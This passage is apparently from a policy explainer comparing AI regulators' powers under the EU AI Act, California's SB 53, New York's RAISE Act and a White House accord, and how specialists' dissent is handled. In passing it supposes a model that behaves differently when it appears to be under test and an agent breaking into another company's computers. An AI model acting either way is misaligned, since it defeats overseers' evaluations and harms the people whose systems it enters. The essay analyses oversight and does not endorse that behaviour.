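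|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | European Commission, which can demand information and test the model | European Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; the public sees the framework | Attorney General, by suing over a violation | No one under this law; fines reach $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The same office and the Attorney General | No one under this law |
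| White House accord | Each company's auditor and board committee | The auditor | Only the company |

The power to receive documents is the weakest of the three because the company chooses what they contain. If Heron's developer recorded the engineer's odd result as a software bug, it could leave the result out of its report to the AI Office and still believe the report was honest and complete. With the power to question, officials could ask for the original test records, but they would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing. The AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a danger, so the company is not the only possible source of that suspicion.

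The Commission could begin using its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It has to follow a legal process to restrict a model, so this power is better suited to a lasting danger than to an agent that is already breaking into another company's computers.

The White House delayed the release of GPT-5.6 without using any of these laws. It acted faster than the AI Act would allow, but nobody could check its decision because there was no definition of a safe model. The same power would let officials approve a model without giving reasons.

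### Who decides inside an AI regulator

The AI Act lets "the Commission" restrict or recall a model but does not name the official who would recommend doing so. The specialists most likely to understand a model work in the AI Office, one part of a large institution, and their view may have to pass through several managers before it reaches anyone with formal authority. A developer that dislikes a specialist's question can also appeal to her superiors, as FAA staff said the aviation industry did.

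The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models but have no legal power to block them. The British institute belongs to the government's technology department, and the American centre to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards. Both were set up to work with developers by agreement. Their authority in practice depends on whether a company or a minister acts on their findings. Like METR, they need developers to keep giving them access, but they can also warn their governments privately.

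These bodies publish research and, in some cases, test results. None of the three appears to have published a procedure for its specialists to dissent, or a record of how its managers settled a disagreement over a particular model. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a report on a model's hacking skill could help hackers. But the NRC also handles sensitive information, and it has published some of its employees' objections. An AI regulator could at least publish the number of dissents it had received and how many had changed a decision.

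AI regulators also have less to measure a company against than the FAA did. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models. Most existing standards predate these models and cover narrower systems. Some practices that developers have adopted may even undermine established risk management methods.

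Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems by cause: experts do not know what to do, AI practice conflicts with older methods, or people agree on what to do but do not do it. A regulator can order a company to carry out an agreed practice, but an order cannot resolve experts' uncertainty about whether a model is safe if it behaves differently when it appears to be under test. If the AI Office asks Heron's developer to explain the engineer's result and nobody understands it, officials have to decide whether that uncertainty should count against the company. The code leaves the first decision with the company, which must judge the risk acceptable before it proceeds. Officials who disagree would have to make the case for a restriction, and the company holds most of the evidence they would need.
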